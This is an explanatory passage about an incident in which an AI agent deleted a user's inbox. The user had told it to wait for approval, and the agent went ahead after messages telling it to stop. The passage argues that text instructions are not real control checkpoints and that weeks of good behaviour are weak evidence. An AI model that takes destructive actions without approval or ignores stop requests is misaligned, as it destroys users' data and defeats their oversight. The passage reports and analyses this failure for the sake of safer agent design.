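One incident can't show how often agents do this. People are more likely to post about a deleted inbox than about the thousands that agents sorted as asked, and this case attracted attention partly because of Yue's job. But it does show that the failure can happen outside a test, to an expert, after a clear instruction. The instruction to "wait for my approval" was only text in the agent's context, as were the messages telling it to stop. It was not a control checkpoint, because nothing in the software required Yue's approval before a deletion.

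The weeks of good behaviour were weaker evidence than they must have seemed. Suppose that the agent had a 5% chance of overstepping each day and that Yue tested it for 30 days. It would still have had a fair chance of a perfect record:

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

Even a much longer trial would have shown only how the agent behaved with the test inbox. Most careful users would move from a small, safe trial to real data, although PC Gamer blamed the loss on a "rookie error".
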